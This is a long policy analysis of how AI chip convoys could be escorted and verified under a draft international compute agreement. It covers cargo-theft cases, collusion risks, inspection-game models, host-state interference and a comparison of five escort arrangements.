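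The best protection for a chip convoy is probably to compare sources of location information that fail in different ways. The control room could check the main tracker against a second, hidden one and against regular calls from the crew. If the escort reported a crash but the tracker showed the lorry 30 miles further on with no sign of trouble, the controller should treat the tracker's data as unproven. Foreign inspectors would need a tracker that the host state didn't control, since a government could fake positions more easily than a gang could.

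### Prices in China and the trail of stolen hardware

Stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount. AI servers may be an exception, because American export controls have made them scarce in China. Nvidia's eight-chip DGX B300 server sells there for more than $1.1 million, compared with roughly $550,000 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. Even five-year-old servers with A100 chips have tripled in price.

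At those prices, a trailer with 80 such servers would be worth about $44 million in the United States and $88 million in China. Thieves would get only part of the Chinese price, since they would have to pay smugglers and dealers, but half of it would still equal the full American price. A chip agreement that put most chips in monitored buildings might make theft even more attractive, because anyone who wanted to train a banned model would probably pay more for the few chips outside them.

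It is much less certain that the stolen equipment goes to China. Cornell estimates that six or seven in ten stolen loads of all kinds end up overseas. Investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components also suggest many go abroad. Officials quoted by NBC suspect that the equipment goes to buyers in countries under export controls, including China. But according to IBTimes UK, nobody has publicly established where individual loads went.

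Stolen equipment has mostly turned up in the country where it was stolen. The trailer from the El Paso case was found empty in Irwindale, California. Its cargo could have been exported through the port of Long Beach, which is not far away, or sold locally, since Irwindale is in greater Los Angeles and there are plenty of buyers there. In June the California Highway Patrol recovered $550,000 of network switches made for Meta, and police near Chicago found a trailer with about $1 million of data-centre equipment. One of the Brazilian graphics cards appeared on a local marketplace, in a listing that showed its serial number. These cases are a biased sample, because American police are far more likely to find goods that are still in America.

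Theft is also a small source of chips compared with smuggling. If Overhaul's $150 million had all been eight-chip servers at the American price, thieves would have taken about 270 servers, or some 2,200 chips. Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China is 100,000. Still, 2,200 chips would be more than enough for a banned training run if one buyer collected them all.

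### What commercial protection achieves

To keep criminals from getting the job, shippers first check a haulier's registration, insurance and history, and they may pay a monitoring service to flag suspicious firms. In Land Line's *Organized crime and sophisticated fraud keep cargo theft losses high*, CargoNet's Keith Lewis says these tools work because criminals now have to put more effort into impersonation. Verisk's figures give him some support, as thefts by criminals who had bought reputable hauliers fell significantly in the second quarter of 2026, particularly in California and Texas. But the checks evidently missed some sales, since the two escort cases reportedly involved recently sold registrations.

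Vetting a haulier is also not enough because, as Verisk points out, a criminal can alter the delivery address after an honest haulier has collected the load. The operator of a chip convoy could forbid the driver to accept a new destination unless the inspection body confirmed it through a separate channel.

Two drivers can take turns, so the lorry doesn't have to stand unattended overnight. This should help prevent thefts of parked trailers, although none of the accounts of these thefts measures how much. However, Fortune (2015) reported that thieves looking through freight listings treated a request for two drivers, or for unusually high insurance, as a sign of valuable cargo. An escort force with its own drivers would not need to advertise the job.

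Tracking has had some successes. A tracker hidden in the cargo led police to one of the stolen trailers near Chicago, according to TechSpot. In Mexico in October 2025, uniformed men with tactical training intercepted two lorries, and the authorities recovered both with the help of remote engine cut-offs, according to Overhaul in FreightWaves' *Borderlands Mexico*. A remote cut-off is the only one of these measures that can physically stop a complicit driver from a distance, but it works only if control room staff know something is wrong and their signal reaches the lorry.

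The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), the trade body whose American branch Cornell chairs, publishes security standards for warehouses and lorries, and companies can have auditors certify their compliance. The accounts of the 2026 thefts don't include whether the hauliers were certified, so the thefts can't be used to judge whether the standards work. After the escort cases, Cornell recommended thorough checks on drivers.

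Mexico would be a good place to test escorts, because thieves there often attack moving lorries. Overhaul found that 64.1 percent of cargo thefts there in 2025 involved intercepting a lorry in transit and that 82 percent of robberies involved violence. BSI describes ways that thieves in the state of Jalisco have also found around escorts. FreightWaves reported that cargo-theft investigations fell by 21 percent in the first five months of 2026, but that attacks killed at least 14 drivers. Neither Overhaul's figures nor the official ones separate escorted loads from the rest, so the decline may have nothing to do with escorts.

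Even separate theft figures for escorted and unescorted loads could mislead, because shippers pay for escorts on their most valuable loads and most dangerous routes. Suppose thieves try to steal those loads ten times as often as others, and an escort halves their chance of success. Escorted loads would then be stolen five times as often as unescorted ones, even though the escorts reduced theft. A fair test would compare similar loads on the same road, preferably with escorts assigned at random. The trade reports include no such test, and the California cases can't replace it because they leave out every escorted load that arrived safely.

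### Who controls the lorry

The California thefts still show a weakness in using escort cars, which is clear even without statistics. An escort car can watch a lorry, call for help and may deter people who want to break in, but the driver decides where the lorry goes. If the driver is working for the thieves, the theft has begun before the escort car leaves the warehouse, and the crash only serves to stop the escort from watching the lorry.

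The time after a crash matters a great deal because a lorry travelling at 60 miles an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square miles after ten minutes, and about 11,000 square miles after an hour. Overhaul now advises companies to treat any separation of lorry and escort as a possible theft. Some escort companies tell their drivers to call the emergency number as soon as they suspect that someone is following them.

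A second escort car would help if its crew had strict orders to stay with the lorry whatever happened to the first car. The crew could keep reporting the lorry's position, but they would still need the police to stop it. Hiring better-qualified people for the same job may achieve less, since the escorts on the Georgia-bound load included off-duty police officers and the collision stopped them too.

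The US Office of Secure Transportation avoids much of this problem because its own agents drive the trailers, with several in each vehicle. A chip escort could do the same, or at least put one of its own people in the cab beside a hired driver, though the two could still collude. Foreign observers would have to ride in the cab too. The draft agreement has inspectors "accompany" major chip transfers but doesn't specify the vehicle, so a host state could put them in a car behind the lorry. If that car were hit, the inspectors could report the crash but could no longer see where the chips went.

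## How escorts could collude or a host state interfere, and what limits it

A driver who wants to divert a lorry with an inspector in the cab has to get the inspector to keep quiet or use force, which is hard to hide. Nuclear sites apply the same idea to their most sensitive material through the two-person rule, which lets nobody work with the material unless a second qualified person is watching. The rule protects a cargo unless both people fail, and the risk of that depends largely on who they work for.

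### What the two-person rule needs

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) sets conditions for the two-person rule. Both people need a clear view of the material and of each other, enough training to recognise an unauthorised act, and a way to report it in time for someone to stop it. The guide warns that the rule stops working if the two become complacent, for example through long friendship.

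A lorry crew could easily fail to meet these conditions. If one escort sleeps while the other drives, the only person on watch is looking at the road. A journey with overnight driving therefore needs at least two pairs of escorts. An inspector who has never seen the inside of a server may not notice a technician removing a chip.

Even a well-designed two-person rule can fail if both people are coerced. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves disguised as police officers went to the managers' homes, kidnapped their families and forced both men to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

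In October 1984, two bodyguards murdered the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Both were Sikhs, and her government had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar that June, which apparently gave both the same motive. One was a long-serving favourite of hers and the other was new to the team, so neither long service nor recent assignment ensured a guard's loyalty.

Bunn and Sagan also cite a 1990 RAND study in which conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes examined, and guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Nuclear security experts seem to underrate the risk of collusion. In a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

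### How the odds change when escorts fail together

Suppose a convoy has three escorts, each with a 1 percent chance of being corrupt on any journey, and a diversion works only if all three help or keep quiet. The 1 percent is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are corrupt on a given journey is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Over 10,000 journeys, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1 percent.

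If two of the three escorts work for a host state that wants the cargo, they will cooperate because their employer told them to. Only the third escort then protects the cargo, and the chance of failure is 1 percent on every journey. Adding seven more of the host state's guards would not change this. Protection depends on the number of independent principals, the governments or organisations that the escorts answer to.

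| Escorts | Who wants the load | Chance that all fail, per journey | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all independent | Thieves | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| Two from the host state, one foreign | Host state | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| Nine from the host state, one foreign | Host state | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| Two from the host state, two foreign with separate principals | Host state | 1 in 10,000 | About 63% |

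The last column is too pessimistic about a host state, because a government is unlikely to approach observers on every journey. Of every 100 foreign observers it approached, 99 would refuse, and any of them could report the approach, so the government would probably face an accusation long before it succeeded.

The table assumes too much independence between escorts, though. If two escorts were each corrupt on 1 percent of journeys, independently of each other, only about one in 200 of their crimes would involve both. In RAND's cases, the share was one in ten. If that share applied to the pair, both would be corrupt on about one journey in 550 instead of one in 10,000. The comparison is loose because RAND's cases came from all sorts of workplaces, but it suggests that multiplying small probabilities can make a crew look much safer than it is.

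A single cause that compromises every escort at once can matter more than the risk of them all failing independently. If, on one journey in 1,000, a gang got hold of a staff list with the home addresses of all three escorts and threatened their families, the expected number of failures over 10,000 journeys would rise from 0.01 to about ten. A fourth escort would hardly help, because their address would be on the same list.

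Extra people also increase the risk wherever one corrupt person is enough to cause harm. For example, anyone in the convoy can leak its route. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of having at least one potential leaker is about 3 percent with three people and nearly 10 percent with ten.

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security because guards can share a common error, each may leave the work to the others, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three reasons, including common errors. A simulation shows only that the reasoning is consistent, not how often real guard forces have these problems. With chips, overconfidence would probably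 most often mean a planner putting 1,000 chips on a lorry because it has six escorts.

### When observers make cheating a bad bet

An observer can deter a government without catching every diversion. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes mathematical models of an inspector and a party that may want to break an agreement. Each side chooses its best strategy knowing the other will do the same.

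*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a simple model in which a state that complies gains and loses nothing, while a state that cheats gains G if undetected and loses P if detected. If the probability of detection is D, cheating yields G × (1 − D) − P × D on average, so complying is the better choice when D is greater than G ÷ (G + P).

If the gain from a violation equals the penalty, inspectors need to detect more than half of violations to deter them. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to detect more than 90 percent. An observer on every convoy who is honest and able to report 99 percent of the time would be enough unless the gain exceeded 99 times the penalty.

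The penalty is the weak part of deterrence in a chip agreement. If only the Executive Council could punish cheating and a suspected member blocked its findings, the penalty would be zero, and no probability of detection below 100 percent would deter cheating. The other government could still respond on its own, so the penalty would depend on how convincing it found the observer's report.

Riding on only half the convoys, chosen at random, might save inspectors money, but it could fail, as Avenhaus's example of bus fares shows. If a fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in 20 means that riding without a ticket costs as much on average as buying one. Munich's checks roughly fitted this formula, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised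 the inspectors before they could check tickets.

A lorry's crew can see whether a foreign observer is in the cab, so a host state could divert a convoy that has no observer. Random checks work better when the host state must decide whether to divert a shipment before it learns what will be checked. For example, inspectors could open random crates at the destination or join a convoy without warning partway along the route.

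If there are too few observers for every convoy, how to assign them depends on how useful a partial team is. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that inspectors should concentrate on a single party chosen at random if each added inspector is more useful than the one before, and spread out if each is less useful. A lone observer has to sleep, so covering one convoy fully may be better than covering two with gaps. Avenhaus also finds that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable, which favours watching the largest loads.

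False alarms harm both sides in this game, so inspectors would rather not inspect a state that seems certain to comply. But a state that expects no inspection has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by announcing an inspection strategy in advance, if the strategy is strict enough to remove the advantage of cheating and the state believes the inspector will follow it. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, deals with games of this kind. A chip agreement could make the commitment believable by writing the observers into the treaty. If the inspection body could drop them after a few quiet years to save money, a patient government would wait until then to cheat.

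### Measures against collusion

**Mixed nationality** means drawing the escorts from different governments, so that no single one can order all of them to keep quiet. This doesn't work if the governments want the same outcome, or if one office pays all the escorts and relays their reports. It also creates a new risk that an escort from a rival country could invent a violation, so reports should include evidence that others can check, such as photographs and serial numbers.

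Assigning observers at random and at the last minute makes it hard to know whom to bribe. If an inspection body has 60 observers, three of them corrupt, and draws two at random for each convoy on the morning it leaves, both would be corrupt on about one convoy in 590. If the assignments became known a week ahead, a gang would only have to corrupt the two observers assigned to the convoy it was targeting.

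Whoever makes the draw could fix it. To prevent this, two governments could each seal a number in an envelope, open the envelopes together and use the sum to select the observers. Neither could steer the result if the other had picked its number at random. Corrupt observers could still wait to be drawn together. Over 1,000 convoys, there would be about an 80 percent chance that two of the three corrupt observers travelled together at least once.

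**Rotation**, which the IAEA guide recommends for two-person teams, prevents the long friendships that the guide warns about. But a new partner won't know how a colleague normally behaves, so he may miss signs of debt or fear. Rotation can also hide a bad record. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The army kept detailed personal files only at each post and destroyed them when someone moved on. Hasan's formal evaluations were all positive, and his colleagues knew that another post would soon be responsible for him. An escort's full record should go with him to each new team.

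**Separate reporting lines** let an observer's report get past a supervisor who wants to suppress it, but each recipient may leave the response to the other. Before the Fort Hood attack, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was monitoring the gunman Nidal Hasan's messages to a suspected terrorist, and neither was. Every report about a chip convoy could go to both governments, with one duty officer in each responsible for acting on it. The lines also need separate equipment, because two reports sent through the same host-state telephone network can both be lost.

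**Rewards for reporting** encourage escorts to speak up when a colleague's behaviour worries them. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the insiders had already worried colleagues or supervisors, but their organisations ignored the signs. Rewards could also make conspiracies unstable, because each member could collect one by reporting the others.

The reward would have to be large, however. At the earlier estimate of $20 million for a trailer of H100 servers, a thief could offer an escort $1 million and still keep most of the proceeds. Rewards also don't help someone whose family is in danger, and they can encourage people to invent threats. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of a Lithuanian nuclear plant partly to be rewarded for his diligence.

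Bonuses for passing tests can also encourage cheating. The contractor guarding Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its results in mock attacks. Its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. If escorts earned bonuses for catching planted errors, someone outside their organisation would have to plant the errors.

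**A second team that inspects the shipment on arrival** can catch what a corrupt convoy crew did on the way. It should answer to a different authority than the crew does, or the same official could silence both teams. It also needs to look inside the crates rather than rely on their seals. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 commonly used types of seal in which testers could defeat every one, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it.

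An arrival count can still miss chips that were never on the list. The IAEA guide warns of insiders who remove extra material under cover of an authorised shipment. Suppose the shipping papers list 80 servers but someone loads 82. If the driver drops off two on the way, the receiving team counts 80 and signs. To catch this, inspectors have to count everything loaded onto the lorry and everything left in the building.

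Testing whether these measures work together is hard because ten staff could form 45 different pairs or 120 different trios of conspirators, each with different access and knowledge. The IAEA guide says it is difficult to write enough scenarios to cover collusion, and suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and the division of duties. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how likely collusion is.

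### How a host state could interfere

Instead of corrupting the observers, a host state can keep them away from the chips. Ordinary government powers are its most useful tools because they give each act of interference a plausible excuse.

| Interference | What an escort can prevent | What an escort can report | What an escort cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused visas or routes | Nothing | The refusal | What happens to chips left behind |
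| Delays | Very little | Where the lorry stopped, for how long, and whether anyone opened it | Whether the official reason is true |
| Staged accident or robbery | A fake robbery with no outside witness | What happened and who took the load | Who ordered it |
| Pressure on local staff | Very little | Unusual behaviour | Private threats |
| Substitution before loading | Nothing, if the crates are already packed | Anything odd about the crates | What was in the racks beforehand |

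**Refused visas and routes.** If no convoy may leave without its observers, a host state that wants to keep its chips in an unmonitored building could delay the move by rejecting an inspector's visa, then blame the inspection body for the missed deadline. A refusal should therefore not extend the time the state has to move its chips, and inspectors should have access to the original building until the convoy leaves.

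The governments could also approve a long list of inspectors and several routes in advance. The host state could remove an inspector from the list at a yearly review but not in the week of a convoy. It could still make a last-minute excuse, such as an illness or a closed road, but each extra inspector and route would make that harder.

A stop at a checkpoint may be a genuine inspection, a chance to open the trailer, or a test of how the observers react. According to the IAEA guide, insiders sometimes trigger an alarm to watch the response, and a government could close a road for the same reason. Observers should log even short stops where nothing seems to be missing. If the load is out of their sight for longer than a set time, they should recount it before it moves on.

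**Staged accidents and robberies.** An escort can usually report whether a crash happened and whether the people who took the trailer wore uniforms, but not who sent them. A smaller emergency could also draw him away from the cargo. The guide warns that an insider might report a fictitious emergency, or create a real one, to cover a theft, and recommends assuming that someone involved in the response could be an adversary. If a fire alarm goes off at a rest stop, one observer should therefore keep watching the trailer, from a safe distance if necessary.

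A host state could put pressure on local drivers, interpreters and technicians through their families, jobs and licences. The threat could be subtle. An official might mention a daughter's university place, and a nearby observer might not understand what he meant. Bringing an outside interpreter would help, as would having foreign inspectors read the serial numbers themselves, so that a technician could not be pressured into misreading them. Neither measure protects the local staff, who may reasonably prefer to know as little as possible.

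**Substitution before loading.** A government that wants to keep some chips could swap them for broken or older ones before the escort arrives. This is probably its safest option, because even an honest convoy would then deliver the substitutes. To prevent this, inspectors have to identify and test the chips while they are still in their racks, then watch the packing. For a building with 80 servers, that might add a day or two to the job.

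Escorting does not cover chips that were never registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the same gap in nuclear inspections, where an early system that focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. According to Baker, better systems have since had no known major failures, but that record would not include undiscovered failures.

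### What should follow an interrupted journey

The response to a loss has to be quick. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections using a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the purpose of an agreement. For a trailer of 640 H100s, a sensible outer bound is about 18 days, the earlier best-case estimate of how long the chips would take to reach the draft's training limit. Inspectors need to detect the loss early enough for someone to act before then.

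A fixed timetable for responding to an interrupted convoy would prevent some disputes. The observers could report the interruption to both governments within an hour. If the load were still there, they would count it on the spot within a day. If it were missing, foreign inspectors would reach the scene within two days, and both governments would receive the evidence within a week. No further convoys would leave that country until the inspectors had finished their count, unless keeping the chips where they were seemed riskier than moving them.

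The evidence also gets worse with time. The IAEA guide recommends reviewing recordings, seals and access logs and making an emergency inventory, and it warns that an insider who isn't identified at the time may be hard to find later. In 2014 someone at the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium drained the lubricant from its turbine, shutting the plant for months. Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* attributes the sabotage to an insider whom investigators had still not identified. Far more people have access to a motorway than to a nuclear plant, so investigators would have more suspects to consider.

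Most interruptions would be innocent. Suppose a host state tries to cheat on one journey in 1,000, and 95 percent of those attempts cause an interruption. Suppose also that breakdowns, weather and mistakes interrupt 2 percent of honest journeys. Then fewer than one interruption in 20 would involve cheating, and an inspection body that accused the host state after every interruption would nearly always be wrong.

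Inspectors can learn more from what the government does next. An honest government has good reasons to let foreign inspectors examine the wreck, interview the driver alone and see the road camera footage, though it might still refuse out of pride or secrecy. To use invented numbers, if honest governments refused access after 5 percent of interruptions and cheating ones after 80 percent, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating from just under 5 percent to about 43 percent. A refusal should therefore count as strong evidence of cheating, but not as proof.

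Physical remains are harder to dispute. If a trailer carrying 80 servers burns out, it should contain 80 damaged metal cases. If inspectors find only 60, someone removed the other 20 before the fire or took them from the wreck. Inspectors would also need to check that the remains came from the right servers, since a careful government could burn old ones in their place.

A pattern of losses can also help reveal collusion or interference, but it takes time to emerge, and a government that wants only one trailer of chips need not create one. If one journey in 1,000 normally ends in a lost load, a country with 500 journeys would average 0.5 losses. It would have three or more by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time. But among 20 such countries, all honest, there would be about a 25 percent chance that at least one had three or more losses.

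Inspectors may be unable to prove that a loss was deliberate before someone uses the missing chips. The agreement could therefore hold the host state responsible for any loss on its territory, whatever the cause. For example, if 640 chips disappeared, the state would have to shut down 1,280 of its declared chips until the missing ones were found. The ratio has to be higher than one to one because a secret chip is worth more to a cheating government than a monitored one.

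This would be unfair to a government that really had been robbed. But if real thieves took one full trailer in every 10,000 journeys, the rule would deprive an honest government of about one-eighth of a chip per journey on average. It would also give the host state, which controls the police, a strong reason to catch the thieves. The rule would be much less effective against a government that was about to leave the agreement, since it could switch the declared chips back on.

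## Who should escort AI chips: five arrangements compared

Escorts who answer to different governments are harder to corrupt as a group, but the host state has to admit them, give them the right to act and let them reach the lorry on time. There doesn't seem to be a published proposal for who should guard a chip convoy. The closest is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has inspectors accompany the host state's authorities but has no rule on guards. The comparison below therefore relies on inferences from cases involving missiles, uranium and stolen servers, and its ratings are judgements.

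This section compares the arrangements by whether the escorts can stop thieves, whether they would report the host state for diverting the chips, whether governments would admit them, and how much of the draft's 120 days would pass before they could start.

### Host-state guards alone

A government's own police and soldiers can carry weapons, make arrests and close roads, and they don't need visas. They could guard a convoy within days of an agreement taking effect. The US Office of Secure Transportation, a national force, has operated for decades without reporting a lost cargo.

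But nobody on the lorry would report the government if it broke the rules. The United States accepted this for Russian warhead trains, where it would have lost only some money if a train had been empty.

The arrangement is easiest to justify for small loads. Inspectors would have time to look for 24 missing H100s, which by the earlier best-case estimate would take about 16 months to reach the draft's limit on training runs, compared with 18 days for a full trailer.

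### Host-state guards with foreign observers

If foreign observers join the escort, the host state keeps its legal powers and an independent witness rides on the lorry. The nearest precedent is the United States and the Soviet Union's inspections of each other's missiles. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START, signed in 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Under both treaties, host officials called the "in-country escort" accompanied the foreign inspectors.

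The United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's observers to sensitive places. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988, six months after the treaty was signed, to watch the gates of a missile plant. They checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans chose to monitor a plant at Votkinsk, which was then closed to foreigners.

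The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, also required each side to submit its list of inspectors within a day of the treaty taking effect, and the other side to issue visas within 30 days of receiving the list. On the same timetable, observers could join chip convoys from about day 31, leaving 89 of the draft's 120 days.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* contains START's rules. Each side could list up to 400 inspectors, and the other side could reject an inspector only if it had convicted or expelled that person or had a criminal case pending against them. But it could reject the monitors who lived beside a missile plant simply because it found them unacceptable. Chip observers would need the stricter rule used for inspectors, because otherwise a host state could turn away anyone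 it expected to be thorough.

Inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats, so the host's police could not arrest them or search their papers. They still had to obey local laws, and the host could have an inspector removed for breaking the inspection rules. START also required inspectors to wear civilian clothes.

If a chip agreement copied the other rules unchanged, observers could do very little on the road. The host supplied inspectors' transport, and its officials controlled their travel. Inspectors could communicate with the host's staff only through those officials, and had to ask them to take any photographs. Inspectors had a right to telephone their embassy on the host's lines from the airport or the inspection site, but the protocol did not guarantee a connection during the drive between the two.

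Inspectors stationed at missile plants were better equipped. The INF protocol let them use their own radios and weigh departing vehicles, and START let them use a satellite link to their own country. Chip observers should have at least a satellite phone, a camera and a seat in the cab. A government could still jam the phone, so a long loss of contact should lead to a recount of the chips.

The INF Treaty's procedure for reports on missile plants is worth copying unchanged. The lead inspector and a host official both signed the report, the host could add comments, and each side kept a copy. Under the same procedure, if a chip convoy stopped for three hours, both governments would have a record of the stop, even if they disagreed about the reason.

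The missile treaties are weaker evidence about watching cargo in transit. Under START, inspectors could not examine a vehicle traveling by road between two parts of a site until it entered the site. Watching gates worked well because missiles are hard to hide, but a server fits in the back of a van. Observers also have no power to stop a diversion.

### Mixed teams from rival states

A mixed team would include an American officer and a Chinese officer, each with some control over the cargo. Neither government would have to trust an international body, because each would hear directly from its own officer.

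The trailer could have two locks, with each officer holding the key to one. Inspectors under the INF Treaty stored their equipment under a similar "dual key" system, so nobody could reach it unless both sides were present. Someone could still cut the locks off, but there would be damage and a witness.

The nearest precedent for a joint escort is the naval one for Syria's chemical weapons, in which Chinese, Russian and Western crews each stayed on their own ships. Officers sharing a lorry cab would not be separated in this way. If attackers blocked the road and the officers disagreed about whether to drive through, someone would need the authority to decide, and the crew would have to practise this together, probably for months.

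Putting armed Chinese officers on an American motorway, or armed Americans on a Chinese one, would also be politically hard. It would be much easier to accept a version in which only the host's guards carry guns and the rival's officer holds the second key, making that officer in effect a foreign observer with some control over the doors.

A mixed team may be more useful in a third country. An American and a Chinese officer escorting chips through Brazil, for example, would each have a reason to report the other's government as well as Brazil's.

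However, Brazil would have to agree. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections required consent from the other countries where the superpowers had stationed missiles. Three days after the treaty was signed, five American allies signed an agreement permitting the inspections, according to the summary in *Agreement regarding Inspections* (2017). Such speed suggests the governments had settled most of the terms beforehand. Negotiators of a chip agreement should do the same with likely transit countries.

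### An armed international or neutral force

An armed force from outside the host state could fight off thieves, and its employer would have no reason to hide the host's misconduct. It would be most useful where the local police are weak or corrupt. The nearest precedent is the British police who guard MOX fuel for Japan, but they work on British ships, under British jurisdiction on the high seas. Putting them on a Japanese road would raise three legal problems.

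**Consent.** A state normally decides who may carry weapons on its territory. If it withdrew consent during a journey, the guards would have to hand over the chips or stay illegally.

**Immunity.** The INF and START immunity rules covered inspectors carrying tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, not armed guards. If a foreign guard with the same immunity shot a driver he mistook for a hijacker, the host could not prosecute the guard unless the guard's government waived the immunity. Governments that host foreign troops usually agree in advance how to handle such cases, in a status-of-forces agreement, but negotiating one with every host could take longer than the consolidation itself.

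**Use of force.** Guards may have good reason to shoot someone stealing a nuclear weapon, because many lives could depend on it. A stolen server doesn't threaten anyone's life directly, and many countries restrict the use of lethal force to protect property. The escort force would need either one set of rules that every host country accepted or different rules in each country.

Using force against the host state is a deeper problem. Suppose police stop a convoy, show a court order and tell the driver to follow them. The foreign guards can either fight the host's police in the host's country or give way, in which case they have done no more than unarmed observers could. Their weapons therefore add protection mainly against thieves, and a competent host state can already provide that.

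Such a force would also be slow to set up. The initial course for American nuclear couriers lasts 21 weeks, or 147 days, so a new force with a course of that length would have no graduates by day 120. Seconding experienced police officers would save training time, but negotiating with each host would still take time.

### Private carriers under audit

Hauliers already move servers for the companies that own them, so they could start at once and with little political difficulty. Belfield proposes that chip suppliers maintain the chain of custody. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international technical body to oversee such a system, with certified third parties auditing the buildings that hold high-risk chips. It warns that custody records could become "symbolic rather than operational" without regular, credible checks.

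American rules for used reactor fuel show how a regulator can control private guards. The company shipping the fuel must ensure that armed escorts who are not local police complete weapons training equivalent to that of guards at nuclear sites, according to FindLaw's *Physical Protection of Irradiated Reactor Fuel in Transit, Training Program Subject Schedule*.

Used fuel is much harder to sell than an AI server, though, and the California thefts suggest that criminals can get control of a haulier that has valid papers. An audit might reveal weak vetting before a theft, but it can't recover a stolen lorry. Private carriers are also unlikely to report the host state, which can withdraw their licences and prosecute their drivers. A foreign carrier might be more willing to report it, but would probably still employ local people.

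### The choice for most convoys

| Arrangement | Stops thieves? | Reports the host? | Would states admit it? | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state guards alone | Usually | No | Readily | Within days |
| Host-state guards with foreign observers | Usually | Yes, if they can communicate | Probably, if the terms are reciprocal | About a month |
| Mixed teams from rival states | Usually, if command is clear | Yes | Reluctantly, unless the rivals are unarmed | Several months |
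| Armed international or neutral force | Yes, once trained | Yes | Seldom on land | A year or more |
| Private carriers under audit | Sometimes | Unlikely | Readily | Within days |

Host-state guards with foreign observers look like the best choice for large loads, because no other arrangement does reasonably well on all four questions. The observers should come from at least two governments or organisations, so that a single corrupt one can't hide a diversion. For small loads, host-state guards or audited carriers are probably enough if inspectors count the chips at both ends. Armed foreign guards make most sense on ships.

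Large loads would have to wait through the first month, until the observers had visas. The governments could avoid most of this delay by exchanging lists of observers before the agreement took effect. But a host state that refused all foreign observers should not be allowed to move large loads with its own guards instead. Its chips would have to stay where inspectors could watch them.

### Secrecy and the 14 days' notice

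Guards want as few people as possible to know a convoy's route, but observers need to know it early enough to join the convoy. The draft agreement requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer.

Two weeks' notice is not unusual. Companies must tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about shipments of used reactor fuel and the more dangerous nuclear materials at least 10 days ahead, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The NRC also requires calls two days and two hours before departure and again on arrival, by secure telephone if the details are sensitive. For exports and domestic transfers under safeguards agreements, the NRC's *Timing of advance notification* normally requires at least 20 days' notice before anyone prepares the material for shipment.

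Under the American rules, the notice to a state about a series of used-fuel shipments also includes an instruction to officials to protect the schedule until 10 days after the last shipment enters the state or sets out from a place within it, according to the eCFR. This is presumably because details of one journey could help someone predict the next.

Everyone who receives these notices is supposed to be on the same side. Cold War rivals told each other much less in advance. Under the INF Treaty, a missile's journey could last up to 25 days. Each side reported the journey within 48 hours after it ended, with at least one location for every four days of travel, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

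START required 24 hours' notice before mobile missile launchers moved to a new base. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications* shows that the notice gave the number of launchers, the starting point, the destination and the date. The country moving the launchers reported locations along the route only after arrival.

A report after arrival would be too late for chip observers to join the convoy. A full trailer of chips could reach the training limit in 18 days, so 25 days on the road is too long. Two or three days would be a more sensible maximum for most lorry journeys. But START's division of the information is useful, because observers need the place and date early but can learn the route later.

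Telling fewer people the route, and telling them later, could make a leak much less likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 people know the route for 14 days, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it on any day. The chance of a leak before departure is about 4 percent. If only six people know the route, and only for the last day, the chance falls to about 0.06 percent.

A chip agreement could release the information in stages.

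| When | What the sender discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | Serial numbers, both sites and a three-day window for departure | Inspection body |
| Two days before | Departure time, crew and vehicles | Observers and loading team |
| One day before | Route, from a list that inspectors have already approved | Convoy commander, control room and one duty officer for each government |
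| During the journey | Live position | Control room and inspection body |
| Within 48 hours of arrival | Full record of the route and stops | Both governments |

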